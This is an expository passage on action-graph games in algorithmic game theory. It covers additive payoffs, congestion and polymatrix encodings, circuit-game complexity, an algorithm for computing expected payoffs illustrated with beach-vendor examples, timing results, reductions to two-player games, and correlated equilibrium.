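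Wiedenbeck and Brinkman think many of their faster data structures for symmetric games are compatible with contribution-independent nodes, but they expect small gains because these action graphs are already compact. Their library, gameanalysis.jl, generates random symmetric games for testing from graphs of actions and contribution-independent functions.

### Additive payoffs

A table is wasteful for a payoff that is a sum of separate effects. In a second extension, Jiang and colleagues allow a payoff function to be additive, which means that the payoff of an action α is a weighted sum of the values at its neighbours:

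u_α = Σ λ_m · c(m).

Here m runs over the neighbours of α, c(m) is the count or function value at m, and λ_m is a fixed weight. The game stores one weight for each neighbour instead of one payoff for each configuration. Since the neighbours may be function nodes, each term of the sum can be any function of the counts.

In the beach game, each spot can have a function node that holds the crowding term, 12 divided by the number of vendors there, in a table of four numbers (12, 6, 4 and 3). The payoff at a spot is then the sum of this node's value, with weight 1, and the vendor counts at the adjacent spots, each with weight −1. The five tables hold 20 numbers, and the 13 weights bring the total to 33. With 20 vendors the total is 113, compared with 1,050 for the version with aggregators and payoff tables.

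The club game, in which a player who chooses red earns the sum of the other red players' numbers, needs no function nodes. The payoff at player 1's red node is 2 times the count at player 2's red node plus 3 times the count at player 3's. Six weights describe the game, whereas the basic action graph needs 15 payoffs.

All local-effect games have additive payoffs, with a function node for each edge of their graph. In an action-graph game, some actions can have additive payoffs while others use payoff tables. A function node could also calculate the sum, but Jiang and colleagues treat additive payoffs separately because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An algorithm can therefore compute the expected value for each neighbour separately.

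### Players with payoffs of their own

In the beach game, giving one rent-paying vendor private copies of the five spots raised the basic graph from 80 payoffs to 236. A simple aggregator for each spot can add up the vendors on both copies, so that every payoff depends on these totals instead of the separate copies. Each set of five spots then needs 80 payoffs, for a total of 160. Using one aggregator for the spot itself and another for all adjacent spots reduces the total to 100.

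The method works just as well for anonymous games, in which payoffs depend only on how many players took each action, but each player may have a different payoff function. Jiang and colleagues represent these games by giving each player a private copy of every action and adding one aggregator for each original action. In a beach game with 20 different vendors, private copies without aggregators would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ payoffs. With two aggregators for each spot, the game needs 1,050 payoffs per vendor, or 21,000 in total.

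### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. In these games, each action is a set of facilities, such as the roads that make up a route. Every facility j has a cost K_j(k) that depends on the number k of players using it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the facilities in the chosen set. Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, so they cannot represent games without one, such as Matching Pennies.

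Jiang and colleagues turn any congestion game into an action graph with additive payoffs by adding two function nodes for each facility. The node p_j is a simple aggregator that counts the players who choose an action that includes facility j. The node q_j has a single incoming edge, from p_j, and converts this count into the cost K_j. Every action that includes facility j has an edge to p_j and an edge from q_j. The edge from q_j has weight −1 because costs reduce payoffs.

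Their small example has two players and three facilities. Player A chooses between A1 = {1} and A2 = {1, 2}, and player B chooses between B1 = {2, 3} and B2 = {3}. With some invented costs, the game looks like this:

| Facility j | Actions with an edge into p_j and from q_j | Cost with 1 user | Cost with 2 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | A2, B1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | B1, B2 | 3 | – |

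Suppose the players choose A2 and B1. The nodes p₁, p₂ and p₃ have values 1, 2 and 1, so q₁, q₂ and q₃ have values 2, 4 and 3. Action A2 has edges from q₁ and q₂, so player A's payoff is −2 − 4 = −6. Player B's payoff is −4 − 3 = −7. If player A switches to A1, p₂ and q₂ both fall to 1, and the payoffs become −2 for player A and −4 for player B.

Computing the total in one node and q_j in another keeps the tables small. A table for q_j indexed by the action counts would cover every combination of counts, but one indexed by the total has only n entries. The action graph therefore takes up about as much space as the congestion game itself. If 50 drivers each choose among 10 routes through a network of 100 roads, the description consists of 5,000 cost values and a list of the roads on each of the 500 routes. The normal form would have 5 × 10⁵¹ payoffs. The action graph does need a node for every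 route, which becomes a problem when each driver has a huge number of routes. A later extension, the resource graph game, lets a player choose several nodes at once.

If players have different costs for the same facility, each player gets a separate set of q nodes, while the p nodes stay as they are.

Gambit cannot read this encoding, because its file format allows edges into function nodes only from actions and stores payoffs only as tables. One can still enter a congestion game by keeping the p nodes and giving each action a payoff table over the numbers of users of its facilities. These tables are manageable for actions that use two or three facilities but not for long routes.

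### Pairwise games and rewards

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game against every other player, must choose the same action in all of them, and earns the sum of the results. The encoding uses a function node U_ij for every ordered pair of players, which holds a table of what player i earns against player j and has incoming edges from all of both players' actions. Each action of player i has incoming edges, all with weight 1, from the n − 1 nodes that hold player i's payoffs. For ten players with five actions each, the 90 tables hold 90 × 25 = 2,250 numbers, compared with 97,656,250 in the normal form.

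Another example is a congestion game in which each player incurs the usual facility costs but also earns a reward that depends on the whole set of facilities they choose. This suits tasks in which the facilities are worth more together than apart, such as two flights that are useful only as a connection. In the action graph, each player gets one more function node, with edges to and from all of that player's actions and a table of the reward for each action.

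Jiang and colleagues present this as a game that no congestion game can represent compactly. Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues had shown that it has a potential function, and every game with a potential function is equivalent to some congestion game. But the standard way to construct that congestion game produces exponentially many facilities.

The claim looks too strong, because a simpler construction exists. Each action can have a private facility that belongs to no other action and whose cost is minus the reward. If player A in the small example earns a reward of 8 for A2, that action becomes {1, 2, x}, where facility x costs −8. When player B chooses B1, player A's cost is 2 + 4 − 8 = −2, which gives the correct payoff of 2. The result is an ordinary congestion game with one extra facility for each action. The coffee shop game is a better example of what action graphs add, because its payoffs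 can be any function of three counts and need not be a sum over facilities.

### Payoffs given by a circuit

Formulas, decision trees or arbitrary programs could replace the payoff tables and would often be shorter. Jiang and colleagues stop at additive payoffs because a more compact representation does not always make computation faster. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's circuit games show how much slower computation can become.

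Circuit games, in which a network of logic gates computes the payoffs of any action profile, remain a common way to model compact games. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) uses them to study the search for action profiles in which players avoid their worst responses. A circuit with 100 input bits per player can describe a game in which each player has 2¹⁰⁰ actions, while an action graph has to list every action.

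Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied how hard it is to check whether given mixed strategies form an equilibrium. In a graphical game, this takes polynomial time. They showed that it is much harder in a circuit game, even if every player has only two actions, by building a game with n + 1 players from any circuit C with an even number n of inputs.

Player 1 can either take a certain payoff of 1/2 or gamble on the output of a circuit C, which is 0 or 1. Each of the other n players provides one input of C. These players play Matching Pennies in pairs, so in equilibrium each of them tosses a fair coin. If C outputs 1 on m of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, gambling has an expected payoff of m/2ⁿ. The strategy profile in which player 1 always gambles and everyone else tosses a fair coin is therefore an equilibrium exactly when C outputs 1 on at least half of its inputs. An algorithm that checks equilibria could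 therefore test this for any circuit.

Questions of this kind are complete for P^#P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by a computer that can count the solutions of an NP problem in one step. Theorists generally believe that such counting is much harder than solving NP problems.

The same difficulty arises in action graphs if function nodes are unrestricted. Each gate of C can be a function node with at most two incoming edges and the value 0 or 1, and these nodes form no cycles because C is a circuit. The output gate has an edge into player 1's gambling action, whose table needs two payoffs. This graph is small and satisfies the definition, but computing player 1's expected payoff exactly is as hard as counting the inputs on which C outputs 1. Contribution independence excludes this graph because its gates have edges into other gates.

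The hardness comes from requiring a very precise answer. If C falls one input short of half, gambling earns only 1/2ⁿ less than the certain payoff, so the permitted error ε must be smaller still. When ε is larger, a program can estimate m/2ⁿ by running the circuit on random action profiles and averaging the results. About 10,000 samples usually give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, however many players there are. But halving the error takes four times as many samples, and with 100 inputs, distinguishing half from just under half would take roughly 2²⁰⁰. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that if ε is constant or shrinks only polynomially, checking an equilibrium of a two-action circuit game is complete for BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Theorists usually regard problems in BPP as tractable.

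Pure strategies don't require averaging payoffs over players' random choices. In a circuit game with two actions per player, checking a pure equilibrium takes at most two runs of each player's circuit. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, as it also is for graphical games in which at most three players affect any payoff.

Finding a mixed equilibrium is less well understood. For two-action circuit games and a constant ε, Schoenebeck and Vadhan proved only upper and lower bounds on the difficulty. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) notes that they left the exact class open. For circuit games with exponentially many actions per player and an exponentially small ε, Schoenebeck and Vadhan proved that the search is EXP-hard even with six players. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, provably contains problems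 that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this search. Nobody has proved the same, without an unproved assumption, for the PPAD-complete problem of finding an equilibrium in a payoff table.

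## Computing a player's expected payoff

Most algorithms that search for an equilibrium spend their time computing expected payoffs. To check whether four vendors on the beach are in equilibrium, a program needs each vendor's expected payoff at each of the five spots. The same 20 numbers also give the smallest ε for which the vendors' strategies are an ε-equilibrium.

Searching for an equilibrium requires computing many expected payoffs. Replicator dynamics, one of the simplest search methods, starts with a mixed strategy that all players share. In each round it multiplies the probability of every action by that action's expected payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It doesn't always end at an equilibrium, so people run it from many starting points. In timing experiments with four actions, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman used 100 starting points and 1,000 rounds, which comes to 400,000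 expected payoffs for one game. Slower methods with firmer guarantees also compute expected payoffs, and some need the payoff Jacobian, whose entries are expected payoffs too. According to Jiang, a fast way to compute expected payoffs speeds up most of Gambit's solvers exponentially.

### The direct sum

Suppose player i chooses action a and every other player j chooses action b with probability σⱼ(b). The definition of expected payoff gives

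V = Σ u(a, the others' actions) · Π σⱼ(aⱼ),

where the sum runs over every combination of actions the others might choose, and the product over the other players j. The number of combinations is the product of the sizes of the others' action sets. With 20 vendors on five spots it is 5¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10¹³. A computer that handled a billion terms a second would need more than five hours for a single expected payoff.

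If a game has no structure, a program has to go through every combination, because each may have its own payoff and skipping one could make the answer wrong. On the beach, though, most of the 5¹⁹ terms repeat the same few payoffs, because a vendor at spot 1 faces only 210 different situations. The difficulty is finding the probability of each situation without going through all the combinations that lead to it.

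### Four vendors, one at a time

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's method, from their 2006 paper, is easiest to follow in a small case. Vendor A stands at spot 1. The others randomise:

- B chooses spot 1 or spot 5, each with probability 1/2.
- C chooses spot 2 or spot 3, each with probability 1/2.
- D chooses spot 1 with probability 1/4, spot 2 with probability 1/4 and spot 4 with probability 1/2.

The direct sum has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 terms. But A's payoff depends only on how many players are at spots 1 and 2, so the method first merges spots 3, 4 and 5 into a single action, "elsewhere". B is now at spot 1 or elsewhere, C is at spot 2 or elsewhere, and D is at spot 1, at spot 2 or elsewhere.

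Next, with A already there, the program adds the other vendors one at a time, and after each addition it records the probability of every configuration over spots 1 and 2.

| At spot 1 | At spot 2 | A only | After B | After C | After D | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/16 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1/4 | 3/16 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | – | – | – | 1/16 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 6 |
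| 2 | 1 | – | – | 1/4 | 4/16 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | – | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | – | 1/16 | 3 |

The program saves work because several action profiles can lead to the same configuration. For example, there are three ways to have two vendors at spot 1 and one at spot 2 after D arrives. There may already be one vendor at each spot, and D joins A at spot 1 (1/4 × 1/4). There may be two at spot 1 and none at spot 2, and D goes to spot 2 (1/4 × 1/4). Or the configuration is already in place and D goes elsewhere (1/4 × 1/2). These probabilities add up to 4/16, and from then on the program doesn't need to track which case happened. The 12 action profiles give only 8 configurations.

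The last step multiplies each probability in the "After D" column by the payoff beside it and adds the results:

(2·12 + 3·11 + 1·10 + 3·6 + 4·5 + 1·4 + 1·4 + 1·3) / 16 = 116/16 = 7.25.

The same procedure gives 6.75 for spot 2, 7.75 for spot 3, 8 for spot 4 and 8.5 for spot 5. Spot 5 is therefore A's best response, and A gets 1.25 less by standing at spot 1.

### The general method

For any basic action-graph game, the procedure for player i and action a looks like this:

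```
# Step 1: merge the actions outside a's neighbourhood
for each other player j:
    for each action b in the neighbourhood of a:
        q[j][b] = probability that j plays b
    q[j][elsewhere] = total probability of j's remaining actions

# Step 2: add the players one at a time
P = { configuration with player i alone on a : 1 }
for each other player j:
    P_new = empty table
    for each configuration c in P:
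        for each b with q[j][b] > 0:
            c_new = c with one more player on b
                    (c unchanged if b is elsewhere)
            P_new[c_new] = P_new[c_new] + P[c] * q[j][b]
    P = P_new

# Step 3: take the weighted sum
return the sum of P[c] * u[a][c] over all c in P
```

An entry that isn't yet in the new table counts as 0.

Jiang's 2006 master's thesis, *Computational problems in multiagent systems*, proves by a short induction that the method is correct. Suppose that after some number of players, the table holds the right probability for every configuration. The next player, j, randomises independently of the earlier players, so the probability that the earlier players produced configuration c and j picks b is P[c] · q[j][b]. Different pairs of c and b are mutually exclusive, and the pairs that lead to the same new configuration cover every way of reaching it, so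 their probabilities add up to the probability of that configuration.

The same calculation is equivalent to multiplying polynomials. Let x stand for a vendor at spot 1 and y for a vendor at spot 2. The strategies of B, C and D become (x + 1)/2, (y + 1)/2 and (x + y + 2)/4. The coefficient of xy in their product is 1/4, which is the probability that exactly one of the three joins A at spot 1 and exactly one goes to spot 2. Adding a player to the table means multiplying by one more factor.

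Players can arrive in any order, but the order affects the amount of work. Jiang and colleagues suggest starting with the players who have the fewest actions left after merging, to keep the table small for as long as possible. For the four vendors, step 2 takes 18 multiplications if D comes last and 19 if D comes first.

### Running time

Let |ν| be the number of actions in the neighbourhood of a, and |C| the number of configurations over it that have positive probability. Merging takes about n|A| operations, because it reads each player's strategy once. In step 2, each of up to n players meets at most |C| configurations and can extend each in at most |ν| + 1 ways. Jiang and Leyton-Brown store the table as a trie, a tree-shaped structure that spelling checkers use for words, here holding lists of counts. Finding an entry takes time proportional to the number of counts, |ν|. The total is therefore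 proportional to

n|A| + n|ν|²|C|.

This estimate assumes that the table is never larger partway through than at the end. This is true because distinct configurations stay distinct when the added player takes a fixed action, so adding a player can't reduce the number of configurations.

The running time is polynomial in the length of the game's description because the description lists a payoff for every configuration that can occur. |C| is at most the number of payoffs stored for action a, so the program never handles more configurations than that at once. If no action has more than I neighbours and I stays fixed, the time is at most of order n|A| + nᴵ⁺¹. A game without structure still takes exponential time, but only because its description is exponentially long.

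Jiang and Leyton-Brown's contribution was step 2. Bhat and Leyton-Brown had already merged distant actions in 2004 and grouped the remaining action profiles by configuration. They could also update the probability from one profile to the next in constant time, but for players with different strategies they still had to visit every profile. With 20 vendors who all use every spot, the number of products that a program must add up for one expected payoff is:

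| Method | Vendor at an end spot | Vendor at a middle spot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sum | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Merging distant spots only | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Merging and adding one vendor at a time | 4,200 | 30,800 |

Small supports reduce the work further, because configurations with probability zero never enter the table. This helps several search algorithms that spend much of their time on strategies that use only a few actions. If all the other players use pure strategies, the table always has a single entry. The steps also work if the probabilities are unknowns instead of numbers, which is useful for algorithms that write equilibrium conditions as equations.

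### Players who share a strategy

When everyone else uses the same mixed strategy, there is no need to add the players one by one. All action profiles with the same configuration are then equally likely, so it is enough to count them. Suppose the n − 1 other players put c(b) players on each action b, where "elsewhere" counts as an action, and each plays b with probability σ(b). The probability of that configuration is the multinomial formula

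(n − 1)! / Π c(b)! · Π σ(b)^c(b).

The fraction in front is the number of ways to assign players to actions, and the second product is the probability of any one assignment.

Jiang and colleagues avoid evaluating this formula more than once. If one player moves from action b to action b′, the probability changes by the factor

σ(b′) · c(b) / (σ(b) · (c(b′) + 1)),

with the counts taken before the move. Suppose A is at spot 1 and the other three vendors choose among all five spots with equal probability. Each is then at spot 1 with probability 1/5, at spot 2 with probability 1/5 and elsewhere with probability 3/5. All three are elsewhere with probability (3/5)³ = 27/125. Moving one of them to spot 1 multiplies this by (1/5 · 3)/(3/5 · 1) = 1, so that configuration also has probability 27/125. Moving a second gives a factor of 1/3 and a probability of 9/125, and moving the third gives 1/9 and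 1/125.

To reach every configuration this way, the program needs a route on which each step moves a single player. Writing each configuration as the numbers of other vendors at spots 1 and 2, one such route through all ten is

(0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (2,1), (1,1), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (0,3).

The route sweeps back and forth. Such a route always exists, and an algorithm that Paul Klingsberg published in 1982 finds the next step in constant time on average. The update divides by σ(b), so actions with probability zero have to be left out first.

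The resulting running time is of order |A| + |ν||C|, usually shorter than the general method's by a factor of about n|ν|. For a vendor at an end spot with 19 identical competitors, the calculation takes 209 updates instead of 3,990 multiplications. In the four-vendor example, the expected payoff is 8.256 at an end spot and 7.656 at a middle spot, so choosing all spots equally often is not an equilibrium.

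If there are several types of player, and players of the same type use the same strategy, the program can combine the two methods. It computes a distribution for each type with the multinomial formula, then merges these distributions as if each type were a single player. For each combination of configurations, one from each distribution, it adds the counts and multiplies the probabilities. In the ice cream vendor game with ten vendors of each type, an ice cream vendor at the westernmost location, I1, faces nine other ice cream vendors, who can produce 55 configurations over the neighbourhood of I1. The ten strawberry vendors can produce 66 and the ten flexible vendors 286. The program merges these three distributions instead of adding 29 vendors one at a time. It has to compute the distributions separately for each type of player whose payoff it calculates, because a strawberry vendor faces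 nine strawberry vendors and ten ice cream vendors. If every player has a different type, this procedure is the same as the general method.

### Games with function nodes

Function nodes complicate the merging in step 1, because an action with no edge into a may still affect a's payoff through a function node.

Step 2 still works with contribution-independent nodes, and only the rule for merging actions changes. Jiang and Leyton-Brown replace each action by its contribution, the list of what one player choosing that action adds to each neighbour of a, and merge actions that have the same contribution.

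Take a vendor at spot 3 on the beach, with an extra node that adds up the vendors at spots 2 and 4, and let B, C and D play as before. A vendor at spot 2 and a vendor at spot 4 now make the same contribution. B is never nearby. C is next to A with probability 1/2 and at the same spot with probability 1/2. D is adjacent with probability 3/4 and out of range with probability 1/4. That leaves four configurations instead of six:

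| At spot 3 | Adjacent | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 3/8 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/8 | 5 |

The weighted sum is 7.75, as in the basic graph.

With other operations, only the update rule changes. Suppose a function node holds the highest bid in an auction, one bidder bids 1 or 3 with equal probability, and another bids 2 or 3 with equal probability. After the first bidder, the highest bid is 1 or 3, each with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the second bidder raises it to 2 or 3 with equal probability. If it is 3, it stays at 3. The highest bid is therefore 2 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4.

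In the coffee shop game, each block has on the order of n³ configurations and there are n players to add, so computing an expected payoff takes time of order n|A| + n⁴. The number of blocks affects only the merging step, whose time grows in proportion to it.

The method does not work for every kind of function node. For example, the number of occupied spots on the beach can't be updated from its old value alone. One can always remove the function nodes and run the algorithm on the resulting basic graph, but this may lose all the compactness they provided. With 20 vendors, each spot's payoff table has only five entries, one for each possible number of occupied spots, while the basic graph has 8,855 configurations per spot. No method can handle every case quickly unless counting the solutions of NP problems is easy, because function nodes can simulate any logical circuit.

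A player's expected payoff can still be computed efficiently in some games without contribution independence. Jiang and colleagues translate the problem into a Bayesian network, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node has a table with the probability of its values for every combination of values at the nodes with edges into it. The network has a node for each player's choice, for the count at each relevant action and for each relevant function node. Standard algorithms can then compute the joint distribution of the quantities that determine the payoff. They take exponential time in the worst case, but polynomial time if the graph's treewidth stays bounded after adding an edge between any two nodes that both have edges into a third.

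For example, suppose ten players in a row pass on a card that initially shows 0. Each player either turns over the card, changing 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, or resets it to 0. An eleventh player can bet that the card will show 1 at the end. A function node for each of the ten players gives the card's value after that player's move, which depends on the previous value and the player's action. These nodes are not contribution-independent because the order of moves matters. Resetting the card and then turning it over gives 1, while the reverse order gives 0. But the network is a chain, and its treewidth doesn't grow with the number of players. If everyone picks either action with probability 1/2 and the card shows 1 with probability p, it will show 1 after the next move with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting from 0, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and so on. Ten of these updates give 341/1024, whereas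 the basic graph would need a payoff for each of the 1,024 action profiles.

Inference on this network is difficult when players share actions. On the beach, every vendor's choice affects the count at every spot, so the network's treewidth is at least the number of vendors. Splitting each count into running totals that change by one vendor at a time solves this problem. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on Bayesian networks that exploits the same kind of structure, and they note that it resembles their own algorithm.

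### Additive payoffs

For an additive payoff, the program only needs the expected value at each neighbour, never the joint distribution of these values.

Because the beach payoff is additive, we can also compute A's expected payoff of 7.25 by taking the expectation of each term separately. The expected number of vendors at spot 2 is the sum of C's and D's probabilities of going there, 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. The number at spot 1, including A, is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so the expected value of 12 divided by that number is 4.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 8. Subtracting 0.75 from 8 gives 7.25. This calculation uses three probabilities for spot 1 and one addition for spot 2, instead of eight configurations.

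The savings are greater in congestion games. In the earlier example, 50 drivers each choose among 10 routes through a network of 100 roads. To find the expected cost of a route, the program computes, for each road on the route, the probability that each of the other 49 drivers uses that road. It then adds the drivers one at a time to get the distribution of the road's traffic, which takes 2,450 multiplications. The traffic on two roads is usually correlated because many routes include both, but correlation doesn't affect the expected value of a sum. In a polymatrix game with ten players and five actions each, a player's expected payoff from an action is a sum of 9 × 5 = 45 products, compared with 5⁹ terms in the direct sum.

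Jiang and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial when each neighbour of the action is either an action or a function node whose own neighbours are actions and contribution-independent nodes. Their encodings of congestion games and polymatrix games meet this condition.

### Measured running times

In 2011, Jiang and colleagues published timings comparing their program with GameTracer, a heavily optimised package that works on the normal form. They used a cluster of machines with 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory each. For each game they drew 1,000 random sets of mixed strategies in which every action had positive probability, and averaged the processor time needed to compute an expected payoff.

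| Game | Normal-form program | Action-graph program |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop, 5 × 5 grid | out of memory beyond 5 players | about 1 second with 80 players |
| Job market, 13 actions | out of memory beyond 6 players | about 0.25 seconds with 24 players |

Memory limits the normal form to small games, as one would expect. A coffee shop game with six players has about 1.9 billion payoffs in normal form, or nearly 15 GB at eight bytes each. The job market game, where people choose a field and a level of education, takes 3.5 GB with seven players.

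GameTracer was faster on the smallest games because the action-graph program does more bookkeeping. GameTracer's running time grew exponentially with the number of players, while the action-graph program's grew polynomially. The two large cases also fit the operation counts. With 80 players, the coffee shop calculation takes about 7 million multiplications in step 2. The job market has only 24 players, but some of its actions have five neighbours instead of three, and the calculation for these takes about 2.3 million.

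In a second experiment on the coffee shop game, the number of players stayed at four while the grid grew to 80 rows of five blocks. The action-graph program's time rose roughly in proportion to the number of rows and stayed below a thousandth of a second. In a third experiment, each action was in a player's support with probability 0.4. GameTracer then took about 60% of its earlier time and the action-graph program about 20%. The action-graph program sped up more because it had fewer configurations to process and fewer ways to extend each one.

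These times are for a single processor from the 2000s, and later work has concentrated on hardware that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The constant-time update for symmetric strategies doesn't suit such hardware, because it computes each probability from the one before. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman instead evaluate the multinomial formula for all configurations in parallel. They calculate the multinomial coefficients in advance and multiply them into the stored payoffs. Each expected payoff is then the sum of these stored numbers, each multiplied by a product of probabilities.

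With five actions, some of the coefficients exceed the largest 64-bit integer once there are more than 32 players. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman therefore store logarithms, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative, which doesn't change the players' incentives. They tested the loss of precision on random games with up to 512 players, and the largest errors were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of payoffs.

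On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, their program computed expected payoffs in a four-action game with 384 players faster than a method using a conventional hash table of payoffs did with 12 players. Replicator dynamics ran about 10,000 times as fast as in earlier software. The gain over the method of Jiang and colleagues is probably smaller, because the hash-table version recalculates a multinomial coefficient for every configuration and their constant-time update does not.

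The same approach works for symmetric action-graph games without function nodes. Each action has its own arrays of neighbourhood configurations and weighted payoffs, with an extra count for players who choose actions outside the neighbourhood.

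## Two consequences: reduction to two-player games, and correlated equilibria

Computing expected payoffs quickly makes it easy to check an equilibrium, but doesn't by itself show how hard it is to find one. Two general theorems help with this for any representation that lists the players and actions explicitly and allows a program to compute expected payoffs in polynomial time. Both apply to action graphs, because they list every action as a node and the player-by-player method computes expected payoffs in polynomial time.

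### From many players to two

Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2006), in *The Game World Is Flat*, proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of such a game reduces to the same problem for a two-player normal-form game whose size is polynomial in the length of the original description. Their theorem requires an arithmetic circuit of polynomial size that computes the expected payoffs from the probabilities in the players' mixed strategies. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers or supplies a constant.

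A circuit has no loops, so Jiang and colleagues unroll the player-by-player method into layers, one for each player added. In the beach example with vendor A at spot 1, the circuit adds vendors B, C and D in turn. The first layer holds b₁, b₂ and b₀, the probabilities that B is at spot 1, at spot 2 or elsewhere. The second layer holds the probabilities of the six configurations possible after C is added. For example, with the same notation for C, the gate for two vendors at spot 1 (counting A) and one at spot 2 computes b₁c₂ + b₂c₁. The third layer adds D and has ten such gates. The last step multiplies each of their results by a payoff from the table and adds the products.

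With 20 vendors, the circuit for all vendors and all five spots needs about two million multiplications. The circuit must work for any strategies, so it has to include every configuration and can't take advantage of small supports. The faster method for players who share a strategy can't be used here because it requires division.

The proof turns the circuit into a graphical game whose players do the arithmetic. Suppose players X and Y choose action 1 with probabilities x and y, and 0 otherwise. Two more players can multiply these numbers:

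- W earns 1 for choosing 0 if X and Y both choose 1, and earns 1 for choosing 1 if V chooses 1.
- V earns 1 for choosing a different action from W.

Let v be the probability that V chooses 1. W expects xy from choosing 0 and v from choosing 1. If v were greater than xy, W would always choose 1, so V would always choose 0, and v would be 0. If v were less than xy, W would always choose 0, so V would always choose 1, and v would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so v = xy in every equilibrium. Similar groups of players add, subtract and compare numbers. Together, these groups compute the expected payoffs of the original game and shift probability away from actions that have lower expected payoffs than the best one. In the last stage of the reduction, two players represent all the players of the graphical game.

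Finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD, so the same is true for action-graph games. Daskalakis and colleagues reached this conclusion independently in a 2008 paper on action-graph games. The problem is also PPAD-complete, because an action graph can encode any graphical game without taking more space, and finding an ε-equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-complete.

The equilibrium problem for action-graph games is in PPAD, as it is for games in normal form, even though the action-graph description can be exponentially shorter. Compact descriptions often make problems harder relative to their input length, as they do for circuit games, but not here. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would therefore also solve action-graph games in time polynomial in the length of their description.

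Jiang and colleagues extend the result to contribution-independent function nodes and additive payoffs, assuming that an arithmetic circuit can also compute the operation that combines the players' contributions. This assumption seems unnecessary because the operation combines fixed integers. A program can compute the results while building the circuit, and only the probabilities have to pass through the gates.

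### Almost at equilibrium or near one

The two-player game has an exact equilibrium in rational numbers, but translating that equilibrium back to the original game gives only an ε-equilibrium. A smaller ε doesn't always bring the result close to an exact equilibrium.

The multiplying players make it easy to build an example. Two players of Matching Pennies each choose heads with probability 1/2. A second pair copies one of these probabilities, the same way W and V produce a product, and a third pair multiplies the original by the copy. Each squaring therefore takes four players, and after ten squarings the last player chooses action 1 with probability 1/2¹⁰²⁴. One more player can bet on this event, earning 1 if it happens and 0 if not, or decline and earn 0.

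This game has 43 players with two actions each, and a graphical game or action graph can represent it with at most 332 payoffs, all 0 or 1. In its only equilibrium, the final player always bets. If that player always declines instead, they lose only 1/2¹⁰²⁴, so the resulting strategies form an ε-equilibrium for an extremely small ε, even though one player's strategy is as far as possible from their equilibrium strategy. Ten more squarings would add only 40 players, and writing ε in binary would then take more than a million digits.

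Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, proved that in some three-player games with a unique equilibrium, an ε-equilibrium can be almost as far from it as possible even when ε is doubly exponentially small. With two players, an ε with polynomially many digits is always small enough to guarantee any desired closeness. Conversely, strategies close enough to an exact equilibrium always form an ε-equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

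They also showed that estimating a single probability in an exact equilibrium of a three-player game, to within any constant error below 1/2, is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. This problem asks whether the square roots of some given integers add up to at most a given integer k. For 2, 3 and 47 with k = 10, the answer is no, because the sum is about 10.002. With longer lists, the difference may be so small that nobody knows how many digits a program needs to compute. Researchers had been asking since the 1970s whether the problem is in NP.

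Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP. It contains the problems of finding a fixed point of a function given by a polynomial-size circuit whose gates add, subtract, multiply, divide, or take the maximum or minimum of two numbers. Nash's adjustment rule is a function of this type. It uses expected payoffs to find the gains, a maximum to count losses as zero, and division to rescale the probabilities. For an action-graph game, the unrolled circuit computes the expected payoffs, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP.

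Computing a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game in normal form is already FIXP-complete. If the circuits that define FIXP may multiply only by constants, the class becomes PPAD. The best general upper bound Etessami and Yannakakis knew for approximating solutions of FIXP problems was polynomial space, a class thought to be much larger than NP.

### Correlated equilibrium

The second theorem concerns an easier kind of equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, illustrate it with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing from different streets, and each can stop or go. Their payoffs, with driver 1's first, are:

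| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Driver 1 goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a traffic light picks one of two drivers with equal probability, and shows green to that driver and red to the other. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so if the other obeys, going earns 5 and stopping earns 4. If the other obeys, a driver who sees red earns 1 by stopping and 0 by going. Each driver therefore does best to obey when the other does, and each earns 3 on average. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 1/2 and earns 2.5 on average, because they sometimes crash.

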